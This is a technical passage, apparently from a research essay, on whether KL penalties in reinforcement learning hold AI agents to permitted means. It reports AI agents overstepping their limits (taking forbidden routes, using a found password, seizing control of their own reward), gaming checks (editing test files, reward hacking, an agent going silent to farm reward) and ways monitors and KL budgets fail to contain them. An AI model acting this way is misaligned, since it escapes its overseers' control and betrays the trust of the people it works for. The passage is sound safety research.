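In recent models, reinforcement learning tends to concentrate its changes at a few token positions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained using the reinforcement learning methods DAPO and SimpleRL. On competition mathematics problems, next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO version and more than 98% for the SimpleRL version. The DAPO version was trained without a KL penalty, so small drift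 at most tokens is not evidence of a penalty.

The researchers also let the base model write the answers and replaced some of its tokens with the trained model's choices where the two disagreed most. With SimpleRL, replacing an average of 38 tokens per answer, about 4%, raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 8% to more than 25%, about the same as the trained model's accuracy. With DAPO, replacing about 280 tokens raised it to more than 44%.

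These figures don't give a KL divergence because the team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at any position. Making a one-in-a-million token near-certain adds 13.8 nats to the KL divergence but only about 0.69 to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. As an illustration, if each of the 38 replacements made near-certain a token that the base model would have chosen one time in three, the KL divergence would total about 42 nats. A budget that allowed that improvement in mathematics would also allow an act with a reference probability of about 1 in 10^18 to become near-certain.

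Useful changes can also require much less KL divergence. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that the divergence between base models and their reinforcement-learned versions peaked at the first two tokens of an answer and stayed small afterward. Training raised the probability of an opening that ends in "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and of an opening with "Alright" from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. By the two-outcome formula, these changes require at least 0.68 and 1.20 nats. When the researchers supplied the "Okay" opening to the Olmo base model, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning.

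The opening of a response can affect whether a model refuses a request, as well as how accurate its answer is. In the base version of Olmo-3-7B, opening with "I'm sorry" led the model to refuse both harmless and harmful requests, while opening with "Okay," reduced refusals and led to more harmful answers. The researchers supplied these openings themselves, and answering a harmful request is not the same as exceeding a permission on a task. Still, a few tokens were enough to change the model's behavior, and they would barely affect the average per-token KL over a long answer.

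In *Sparse but Critical*, reinforcement learning mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible. Where the trained and base models' distributions differed most, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Some methods promote unlikely tokens more often. The one in *Rebellious Student* (2026) made tokens with a base probability below 1 in 1,000 the first choice more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with. Making one such token near-certain uses at least 6.9 nats of the KL budget.

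However, a rare course of action can consist of tokens that are not individually rare. If the reference policy makes each of five successive choices one time in ten, the probability that it makes all five is 1 in 100,000. Making all five near-certain raises the KL divergence to about 11.5 nats, or 2.3 per choice, and no single step looks unusual. A developer who checks only for improbable tokens could miss the change.

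Researchers often report drift in forms that can't be compared directly with the divergence an act requires. *Features as Rewards* (2026) averages the divergence over the tokens in selected parts of an answer. Shenfeld and colleagues and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) both compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, and both used the reversed divergence, KL(reference ‖ trained). As the password example showed, how rare an act used to be hardly affects the divergence in that direction, so a low value is weak evidence that forbidden acts have stayed rare.

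KL figures for whole texts, measured in the usual direction, are available where researchers chose a KL target or budget. The next table lists some of these alongside a hypothetical agent and shows, for each total, the rarest act under the reference policy that could become nearly certain.

| Setting | Tokens | Total KL, nats | Nats per token | Rarest act it could make near-certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
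| Ziegler and colleagues, descriptive text | 24 | 6 | 0.25 | 1 in 400 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful text | 24 | 10 | 0.42 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Cohen and colleagues, smaller budget | 256 | 10 | 0.04 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Cohen and colleagues, larger budget | 256 | 20 | 0.08 | 1 in 485 million |
| Hypothetical agent | 20,000 | 10 | 0.0005 | 1 in 22,000 |

The three settings with 10 nats differ more than 800-fold in divergence per token but have the same value in the last column.

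### What a budget guarantees

Any finite KL budget rules out acts to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues point out that other ways of limiting drift, such as capping total variation distance, do not. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Under a limit of 0.05, an act that the reference policy never commits could still have a probability of up to 5%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward gain probability. If those actions are overreach, the limit lets overreach become more likely while no other actions do.

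Language models hardly ever assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the guarantee depends on how close to zero they get. The 1% limit in the second example required a probability near e^−1006. A model could easily give one particular page of text a probability that low, but it is much less likely to do so for an act that takes a single short command. If only one ten-token command would work, the model would have to give its tokens an average log-probability of about −100 nats. Usually several different commands would work, and their probabilities add up.

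Editing the training data can make a behavior much rarer without getting near this level. Wang and colleagues replaced the word "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for a late stage of pretraining. The probability of "Okay" after the punctuation that usually preceded it fell from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. The KL divergence needed to make the word near-certain rose from 1.9 to 14.5 nats, but a 10-nat budget would still allow a probability of about 73%. The model could also still reason well when the researchers supplied "Okay" themselves.

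The guarantee strengthens as the budget shrinks. With 0.1 nats for the whole trajectory, an act with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy can rise to a probability of only about 1.2%, and a one-in-a-trillion act to about 0.5%. But such a budget would allow little learning, since even the change in Olmo's two-token opening required at least 0.68 nats. At budgets that allow useful training, a KL limit reliably keeps an act rare only if the act's probability under the reference policy is zero or astronomically small.

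## How reward and penalty together choose between permitted and forbidden routes

A KL budget limits how common an overreaching act can become, but the reward determines whether training pushes toward that limit. Under a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the training objective combines the reward and the reference policy as follows:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all trajectories y on the given task, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call this policy an exponential tilt of the reference policy.

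### Where the formula comes from

Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β · ln Z + β · ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)]. Putting this into the training objective for an arbitrary policy π makes the reference policy cancel out and leaves

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β · ln Z is the same for every policy, so the objective is highest only when KL(π ‖ π*) is zero, which happens when π equals π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this identity to describe training under a KL penalty as an attempt to match a fixed target distribution.

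Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the target as the result of updating a belief. Bayesian inference starts with prior probabilities, multiplies each by the strength of the evidence for it, and rescales the results. The reference policy supplies the prior, and e^(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, so the same reward counts as stronger evidence when β is smaller. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of any passing trajectory against any failing one by e^10, or about 22,000.

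Unless the score also reflects the method, the target policy's only information about acceptable means comes from the prior. Korbak and Perez also separate choosing a target from approximating it. Overreach can arise because the target itself gives it a high probability, or because training fails to reach a target that gives it a low one.

### A possible task and an impossible one

When two trajectories earn the same reward, the exponential factor and Z cancel from their ratio:

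π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂).

With pass/fail rewards, any two successful routes therefore keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the ideal result as a filter that changes how often responses pass but not the mix of passing responses.

Suppose the reference policy completes a task by permitted means in 10% of its attempts, by forbidden means in 0.1%, and otherwise fails. At β = 0.1, the three outcomes have weights of about 2,203 (0.1 × 22,026), 22 (0.001 × 22,026) and 0.9. After rescaling, the agent succeeds by permitted means 99% of the time and by forbidden means about 1%. Training has made overreach about ten times as common, but overreach still accounts for one success in 101, as before.

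Now suppose that permitted means can't complete the task. In OpenAI's report, one such task involved a post whose "updated" time couldn't be set through the interface. The forbidden route still has a weight of 22, and the only alternative is failure, with a weight of about 1, so the trained policy takes the forbidden route about 96% of the time. The KL divergence is 6.4 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.64, less than the 0.96 gained in reward.

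The table below repeats both calculations for other values of β. Its last column shows how probable the forbidden route must be under the reference policy to reach a probability of one half on the impossible task.

| β | Possible task: permitted success | Possible task: forbidden success | Impossible task: forbidden success | Reference probability that leads to one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.23% | 0.27% | 1 in 4 |
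| 0.3 | 75% | 0.75% | 2.7% | 1 in 29 |
| 0.2 | 93% | 0.93% | 13% | 1 in 150 |
| 0.145 | 98% | 0.98% | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.99% | 96% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0.99% | nearly 100% | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

On the impossible task, the probability of taking the forbidden route reaches one half when 0.001 · e^(1/β) equals 0.999, which gives a β of about 0.145. Damani and colleagues tried β values of 0.001 and 0.01, and other recent experiments that varied the penalty used about 0.005 to 0.02. With coefficients that small, the formula implies that the policy will almost certainly take the forbidden route on an impossible task unless the reference policy almost never takes it.

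A β of 0.2 looks like a reasonable compromise for the tasks in the table, since it keeps most of the benefit on the possible task and holds overreach on the impossible one to 13%. It works only because the reference policy takes the permitted route a hundred times as often as the forbidden one. If the reference policy could solve a harder task by permitted means only once in 1,000 attempts, the same β would hold success on that task to 13% too.

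Dymetman gives the β needed to reach a target pass rate μ when the reference policy passes with probability A:

β = 1 / [ ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A)/A) ].

A 90% pass rate requires a β of 0.45 if the reference policy passes half the time, 0.23 if it passes 10% of the time, and 0.11 if it passes 1 time in 1,000. On an impossible task, a β of 0.11 would also raise a forbidden route's probability from 1 in 1,000 under the reference policy to 90%. A developer therefore can't choose a β that teaches rare permitted solutions without also teaching equally rare forbidden ones wherever nothing else earns the reward.

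Because the same β has such different effects on different reference policies, Dymetman suggests that developers specify the pass rate they want and work out β from it. This makes training results easier to interpret. On an impossible task, however, the model can pass only by overreaching, so a target pass rate of 90% means overreach in 90% of attempts.

### Small differences in reward

Two routes keep their old relative odds only if they earn the same reward. If one earns Δ more than the other, the formula multiplies its odds relative to the other by e^(Δ/β). At β = 0.01, an advantage of 0.05, perhaps a bonus for finishing quickly, multiplies those odds by about 148. A forbidden shortcut with that advantage would become more common than the permitted route even if it had been a hundred times rarer.

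The same sensitivity can work against overreach. Suppose a monitor catches the forbidden route 10% of the time and cancels the reward, which lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.9. At β = 0.1, the forbidden share on the possible task falls from 1% to about 0.4%, and a smaller β would reduce it much further. On the impossible task, the forbidden share falls only from 96% to 89%, because 0.9 is still far more than the zero reward for an honest failure.

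To remove the incentive there, developers would have to lower the average reward for overreach to the reward for failure, for example by subtracting a large amount when the monitor catches it. They could also give the full reward for an honest report that the task can't be done. If the reference policy gives such a report in 5% of attempts, the forbidden share under the formula falls from 96% to about 2%. But to reward these reports correctly, developers would have to know which of their tasks are impossible.

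### Rewards normalized within a group

The coefficient in a training configuration may differ from the β to use in the formula. Dymetman describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the dominant algorithm for training on automated pass/fail checks. For each task, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation s of the group's rewards.

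Subtracting the average leaves the best policy unchanged, because it shifts all rewards for the task equally. If the software adds the KL penalty separately, dividing by s rescales only the reward. The balance between reward and penalty is then roughly what an undivided reward would give with a penalty coefficient of β · s.

When a fraction V of a group passes, s is the square root of V(1 − V), which is at most 0.5. In a group of eight, s is 0.5 when four responses pass and 0.33 when one or seven do, so a nominal β of 0.02 acts like 0.007 to 0.01. If all or none pass, the group provides no reward signal. In the impossible task, a developer would need a nominal β of about 0.29 to hold the forbidden route near one half.

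Larger groups can weaken the penalty further, since a single success among 64 responses gives an s of only 0.12. The effect disappears if the developer subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalizing, because both are then divided by s.

### Why real training misses the optimum

The formula describes the best of all conceivable policies. A trained policy can differ from it because training changes a single network in small steps, and the same parameters serve every task. Li and colleagues studied this gap in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, with the 100 two-digit strings as possible answers. The checking program accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer per problem, so the experiment was a test of reward hacking rather than overreach.

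The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up an average of 12.8% of accepted answers, and the formula predicts that this share stays the same. When each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%. When one wrong answer was accepted for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so the average alone is weak evidence. The evidence is clearer with GRPO, which raised the share by 66 percentage points, and with plain gradient descent, which raised it to 100% and reduced accuracy to zero.

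A short calculation shows where the effect comes from. If the average pass rate is V, training pushes an accepted answer up in proportion to 1 − V and a rejected one down in proportion to V. Suppose the model gives some wrong answer equally often on every problem, and the check accepts it on a fraction u of them. The net push is then proportional to

u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V = u − V.

The wrong answer becomes more common if it works on a larger fraction of problems than the model currently passes. As V rises during training, an answer that was becoming more common can start to become less common. Real models don't give an answer equally often on every problem, so Li and colleagues weight u by how often the model gives the answer on each one. They present the rule as a guide to the direction of change rather than an exact threshold.

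To check whether shared parameters were responsible, they gave each problem its own copy of the network. The result then no longer depended on how many problems shared the answer, and the copies still reached 96% accuracy when an answer was accepted for every problem.

The result suggests that a general trick is more dangerous than the formula implies. A permitted solution usually has to fit its task, while overwriting a test or using administrator rights may work on hundreds of tasks. Li and colleagues suggest this is one reason studies disagree. In Countdown-Code, edits to the test file worked on every problem and grew from rare to dominant. Zhang studied test suites with gaps specific to each task and found no growth in accepted wrong programs. Li and colleagues have not tested their explanation on the models from these studies.

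The experiment also varied the KL penalty. When the wrong answer worked on only one problem, raising β to 0.3 returned that answer's share to its starting level and reduced accuracy from 98% to 82%. The penalty held the model to the reference policy's mixture of right and wrong answers, although training without the penalty would have produced a better mixture.

### The effect of a head start

Even without shared parameters, gradient training does not preserve the odds between routes with equal reward. For a single task with one permitted response, one forbidden response and one failing response, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the rate at which the log odds of the forbidden response against the permitted one change:

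(1 − p) · (p_H − p_G).

Here p_H and p_G are the probabilities of the forbidden and the permitted response, and p is their sum. Moya and colleagues call the forbidden response an accepted error and the permitted one a correct answer. Whichever response is already more common gains on the other, because the model samples it more often and training therefore reinforces it more. In the possible task above, the permitted route starts at 10% and the forbidden one at 0.1%, so this effect should push the forbidden share below the 1% that the formula predicts. The effect does not hold back the forbidden route in the impossible task, where no permitted route competes with it.

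In a network that shares parameters across tasks, a route with a small initial share can still grow. Moya and colleagues show that the update that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also favor accepted errors over correct answers. In their training simulations, accepted errors initially made up 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted responses. At 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30% it first improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. There is no reason to expect the outcome to change at the same shares in other settings.

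They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checking program tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the correct ending and a wrong beginning. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% answers copied from the hint and 40% rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO. On test prompts, 99.4% of its answers passed and 2.2% were correct. If the fine-tuned model had reproduced its training mixture, then by the formula, about half of the passing answers would have been correct at any β.

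In such a case, Moya and colleagues find that if training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial pass rate. The probability of accepted errors can then differ from its reference value by at most the square root of half the divergence. With an initial pass rate of 10% and a β of 0.1, the divergence could reach 9 nats, which limits the change to 2.1. A probability can't change by more than 1, so this limit rules nothing out. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 would require a β of at least 45.

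They also prove that no method using only the policy, the reference policy and the pass/fail results can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Swapping the labels "correct" and "error" among the accepted responses would leave every reward, probability and update the same but reverse the desired change. They address this by auditing some accepted responses and using the findings to correct each update. Correctness reached 95.2% when they audited a quarter of accepted responses.

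This proof is a weaker argument against using the KL penalty as a brake on overreach than it first appears, because it treats every labeling of the accepted responses as possible with the same reference policy. The argument for the brake assumes that the reference policy, having learned from people, usually gives permitted routes a higher probability. Where this is true, the penalty provides information that the pass/fail results lack. In the digit experiment, fine-tuning had made copied answers as common as correct ones, so the model's initial probabilities did not provide this information.

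### Collapse onto one route

Training on pass/fail rewards also tends to reduce variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2026) shows that with a small β and equal rewards, the target distribution itself tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region, whatever algorithm the developer uses. This is consistent with the rule that equal rewards preserve odds, since a kind of solution that is much more likely than the others under the reference policy remains so under the target.

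Dymetman describes a further collapse, away from the target. A network can easily learn to repeat one passing answer, but it may be unable to produce all the passing answers in the right proportions. In the objective, a gain of x in pass rate offsets x/β nats of KL divergence. When β is small, a policy that nearly always passes with one memorized answer therefore scores higher than a more varied policy that fails slightly more often.

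He illustrates this with sequences of three tokens that pass if the first and last tokens match. The model could see only the previous token, so it could not learn the rule in full. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on three of the nine passing sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one.

For an agent, such a collapse could eliminate overreach or make it universal, depending on which route remains. A permitted route has an advantage if it starts out far more common. But a forbidden route that works on many tasks may be easier for the network to learn than a separate permitted solution to each. Impossible tasks add to this risk because only the forbidden route earns reward on them, and training on them may, through shared parameters, strengthen that route on tasks that have permitted solutions. No experiment described here tested that combination.

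Some methods for restoring lost variety could make overreach worse. GX-Chen and colleagues rescale rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to every high-reward region. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. If a permitted and a forbidden route both earned 1 and counted as separate outcomes, and there were no KL penalty, this second method's target would give each route a probability of 50%. In the possible task, the forbidden share would rise from 1% to 50%.

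### Averages that hide the impossible tasks

Combining results across tasks can make training appear to favor overreach even when every task follows the formula exactly. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are like the possible one above and half are like the impossible one. Under the reference policy, about 2% of all successes come from forbidden means. After training at β = 0.1, 49% do, although the odds between successful routes have not changed on any task. The share rises because the impossible tasks, which contributed almost no successes before training, now contribute nearly half.

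Li and colleagues recommend averaging the share task by task for this reason. In the example, that average is about 50% before and after training, because every success on an impossible task already used a forbidden route. The average correctly shows that the mixture has not changed, but it does not reflect the rise in overreach from rare to routine. A developer concerned with overreach also needs to know how often the agent overreaches on each task, across all attempts.

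### Rewards without a maximum

Pass/fail rewards can't exceed 1. The reward models that developers train on human preferences produce scores with no such ceiling, and research on KL penalties and reward hacking began with them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judgment and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the true reward with

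R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but brought no measurable gain in true reward there. It worked much like stopping the training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Moya and colleagues review later experiments showing that reward hacking also occurs when automated checks replace the learned reward model. Combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

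In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined how bad the outcome can be when the reward has no maximum. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any KL limit ε above zero, some policy has an average reward above M and a divergence below ε.

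The construction moves a little probability onto extremely high scores. Suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t², and the aim is to add at least 10 to the average reward. One policy does this by raising the probability of scoring above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%. By the two-outcome formula, its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.08 nats. Another policy also adds at least 10 by raising the probability of scoring above one million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. Raising the threshold further can make the divergence arbitrarily small.

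With a light tail such as e^(−t), the same construction has a KL divergence of about 10 nats at any high threshold. Capping the likelihood ratio of every behavior would also block the construction, which multiplies the probability of high scores by 10,000 in the first case and 10 million in the second.

If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the true reward need not improve. The policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but rarely produces output that the reward model badly overrates. In the exponential-tilt formula, a heavy tail makes Z infinite for every β, so no best policy exists whatever the coefficient. Kwa and colleagues also show that if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, relaxing the penalty can raise the true reward without limit. Independence is a strong assumption for overreach, where a forbidden act often raises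 the measured score because it is forbidden and therefore easier than honest work.

They used discrete optimization to search for high-scoring text and found that the tails of the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed errors. They caution that future reward sources could behave differently. For example, an agent rewarded by trading profit might face a much heavier tail than one scored by a preference model.

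Pass/fail rewards fall outside the theorem because a reward with a maximum can't have a heavy tail. With such a reward, Z is always finite, and a policy very close to the reference policy can't have a much higher average reward. Unlimited reward at almost no KL divergence is therefore impossible, but the forbidden route can become likely with much less reward. In the impossible task, its probability reached 96% with a reward of 1 and a divergence of 6.4 nats.

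## Why closeness to an imitation of people can fail in new situations

The calculations so far took the reference policy's probabilities as given. A KL penalty could keep an agent to acceptable means if the reference policy gave a low enough probability to every act that people would refuse to commit. Cohen and colleagues argue that a good imitation of people can't assign such low probabilities in new situations, however well the people behave. They assume only that the people being imitated (the trusted policy) avoid the particular outcomes that developers worry about.

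### Close to the imitation but far from the people

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, as Cohen and colleagues prove with a coin toss in their Proposition 1. Ordinary distances do, so if a school is within a mile of a station and the station is within a mile of a shop, the school and the shop are at most two miles apart. But a trained policy can be far from the people even when it is close to the reference policy and the reference policy is close to the people.

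Suppose the trusted policy is a coin that never lands heads, and the reference policy is an imperfect copy that lands heads 1% of the time. The KL divergence of the trusted policy from the copy is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. If the trained policy is identical to the copy, its divergence from the copy is zero, but its divergence from the trusted policy is infinite because it sometimes lands heads and the trusted policy never does. Making heads rarer in the copy brings the trusted policy's divergence from the copy as close to zero as one likes, but the trained policy's divergence from the trusted policy stays infinite as long as heads remains possible.

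The same can happen with the password found in a log. Suppose people never use such a password, but a model trained on their conduct assigns a 1% probability to using it. An agent that uses it half the time has a KL divergence of 1.61 nats from the model but an infinite divergence from people. Even if people used such a password one time in a billion, the agent's divergence from them would be 9.7 nats.

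Training a model to predict people's actions reduces KL(trusted ‖ reference), which averages over what people do. Giving a small probability to something people never do barely increases this divergence. The penalty limits KL(trained ‖ reference), which averages over what the agent does. Keeping both small does not limit KL(trained ‖ trusted), the divergence that matters for overreach.

### An imitator that considers every program

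More data might be expected to shrink a 1% error to almost nothing. The paper's main result, Theorem 1, therefore concerns an imitator that learns from data about as well as any could. A Bayesian imitator has a list of hypotheses about how the people choose their actions. It gives each hypothesis ν a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayesian inference, using the probability that each hypothesis gave to what the people did. Its own prediction is the weighted average

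ξ(a | h) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(a | h),

where h is the history of actions and observations so far, and w(ν | h) is the current weight of ν.

Cohen and colleagues use the broadest version, Solomonoff induction, whose list contains every hypothesis that a computer program can express. A program of n bits gets a prior weight of 2^(−n). The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

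Such an imitator can't rule out certain unwelcome hypotheses. Suppose records show that an employee followed the rules on every day that a supervisor was in the building. She may always follow the rules, or she may follow them until the first day without a supervisor and then do whatever benefits her most. The second hypothesis takes a few more words to state, so it starts with a lower weight, but both fit the records equally well. More records of supervised days can't change their relative weights.

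Theorem 1 makes this precise. Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now. Let U be a function that gives every complete history a score between 0 and 1, for example by adding up rewards, and let V* be the highest expected score that any policy can reach from this point. For every target v below V*, there is a policy π with an expected score above v and

KL(π ‖ ξ) < Δ · ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d.

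The constant d covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies by it, so the printed limit is looser but still holds. The expected scores are calculated from the imitator's own predictions of how the environment will respond.

Once something new and easy to describe has happened, a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward lies within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator. This limit does not depend on how the people behaved, how much data they provided or how long the agent keeps acting.

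### The proof

For any hypothesis ν on the list, some program computes it. A second program can do the same until E happens, then search for a policy with an expected score above v and follow it. This second program computes a new hypothesis, ν′. It needs a test for E, the scoring function and a number at which the search can stop. The search can compute expected scores only when they are multiplied by ξ(h), the probability the imitator gave to the history, so that number is v · ξ(h).

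The second program is at most Δ bits longer than the first, so the prior weight of ν′ is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν. Until E happens, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, and no evidence can shift weight from one to the other. Every hypothesis has a counterpart of this kind. Since the weights of all hypotheses add up to 1, the counterparts together hold a weight of at least 2^(−Δ) at the moment E happens. From then on they all predict the same reward-seeking policy π, so for any sequence of actions a,

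ξ(a) > 2^(−Δ) · π(a).

The likelihood ratio between π and the imitator is therefore always below 2^Δ, so its logarithm is below Δ · ln 2. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm, so it is also below Δ · ln 2.

Most of this divergence comes from the agent's first few actions. Suppose the reward-seeking hypotheses have a combined weight of one in a million, and all other hypotheses give each of the agent's actions a probability of one in ten. The first six actions add 13.1 nats. By then the imitator assigns the reward-seeking hypotheses a weight of about one half, and even millions of later actions add another 0.7 nats in total.

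The agent can also save its KL budget until E happens, because copying the imitator before then uses none of it. This works if the task does not require urgent action.

Overreach is not part of Theorem 1, so Cohen and colleagues connect the two by considering an agent that could take control of its own reward and set it to the maximum for all later steps, which would mean thwarting the people in charge of it. They think it fairly plausible that only unsafe strategies like this would permanently secure nearly maximal reward. If honest work earns nearly as much, the theorem gives no reason to expect overreach. The theorem also shows only that a reward-seeking policy exists within the limit, and an agent must still be capable enough to find it.

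The size of Δ also matters, and the paper gives no number for it. A budget of 10 nats covers about 14 bits of extra program, and 20 nats cover about 29 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary program text. A search procedure written in a common programming language would take hundreds or thousands of bits, and at 1,000 bits the theorem's upper bound on the divergence is 693 nats. The theorem therefore does not establish that an agent with a 10-nat budget can pursue nearly maximal reward, although the divergence the agent needs may be far below the bound. The result is more worrying for per-token limits, because the total divergence they allow exceeds any fixed figure on a long enough trajectory.

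### Why more data barely helps

The amount of human data does not appear in the limit because data can separate two hypotheses only where their predictions differ, and ν and ν′ differ only after E. Records of what people do after E would count against every ν′, so developers can correct the imitator for any new situation they foresee and demonstrate, but they would have to foresee every such situation.

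More data does use up the simplest events. Once these have happened, only more complicated ones are still new, so K(E) rises and the agent needs a larger KL budget. But this rise is very slow. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed.

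The proof uses the event "step T has arrived," which is new when it happens. Describing this event takes about as many bits as describing the number T, and very large numbers can have very short descriptions. For example, 10^1000 has a thousand zeros when written out, but the expression has only seven characters. However long the agent has been running, some later step has a short description. A result that Zvonkin and Levin published in 1970 gives the rate at which the shortest such description grows.

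Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in an adult's past month with the simplest one in the second month of life. They also cite self-driving cars, whose developers keep finding unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The driving example is more persuasive than the proposition, because the proposition covers all future time. The next very simple new event might be the arrival of step 10^1000, and no agent will run that long. During a limited deployment, new events could become complicated much faster than the proposition suggests.

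### From an ideal imitator to a real network

No computer can calculate the predictions of Solomonoff induction exactly, and Cohen and colleagues call its lack of realism the main limitation of their negative results. They defend it as a formal description of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. If regularization fails with such a reasoner, they argue, developers should be wary as real systems become more careful and open-minded. They also cite OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

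Part of this defense is strong. Training on text heavily penalizes a model for nearly ruling out a continuation that then occurs, so a well-trained language model gives many unlikely continuations some probability. But nothing ensures that a network gives "follow the rules until E, then maximize reward" a weight that matches its description length. The robot policies that Rudner and colleagues studied became far too certain in unfamiliar situations. A network with that fault could give a forbidden act much less probability than a Bayesian imitator would, or much more.

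The claim that the agent incurs the divergence only once depends on an ideal imitator, which predicts the reward-seeking policy well after the switch because some of its hypotheses carry out the same search. A real reference model can't predict the moves of a much more capable agent, so every surprising move adds to the divergence. During a long and original break-in, the total would keep rising. If the agent repeats a routine that the reference model can continue once it has begun, such as editing one test after another, the total stays near its initial level. The penalty should therefore restrain original kinds of overreach better than familiar ones, and this protection should weaken as reference models get better at predicting capable agents.

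The problem requires an optimizer as well as an imitator. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. This is compatible with Theorem 1. An agent that only sampled from the imitator could turn to reward-seeking, but only with the small probability the imitator assigns to it, while reinforcement learning searches for such behavior and makes it common.

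### The teacher that fell silent

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real predictive model, Mixtral, in the experiment where an agent playing a teacher learned to say nothing. DistilBERT, which scored the student's replies, gave an empty reply only half the maximum reward. But empty replies took up almost no space, so the agent could collect many rewards by staying silent before the conversation reached its length limit. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for even more replies. Like the switch to silence, this change added to the divergence practically only once.

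The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token, as in ordinary training, but could not find a value that worked. When the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter. When they set the penalty high enough to prevent this, the agent never learned to earn much reward. They therefore built the budget into the network, which chose at each token what fraction of its remaining nats to use. During the first 3 million training steps, they raised the budget gradually from zero to its final value.

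They ran the experiment three times with 20 nats and four times with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is defensible in a study of what strong optimization finds, but it means the 10-nat results describe only the runs in which optimization succeeded.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it favored each side, with 95% confidence intervals in percentage points.

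| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% (± 3.6) | 4.0% to 96.0% (± 2.2) |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% (± 4.1) | 29.0% to 71.0% (± 5.1) |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% (± 4.3) | 14.3% to 85.7% (± 4.0) |

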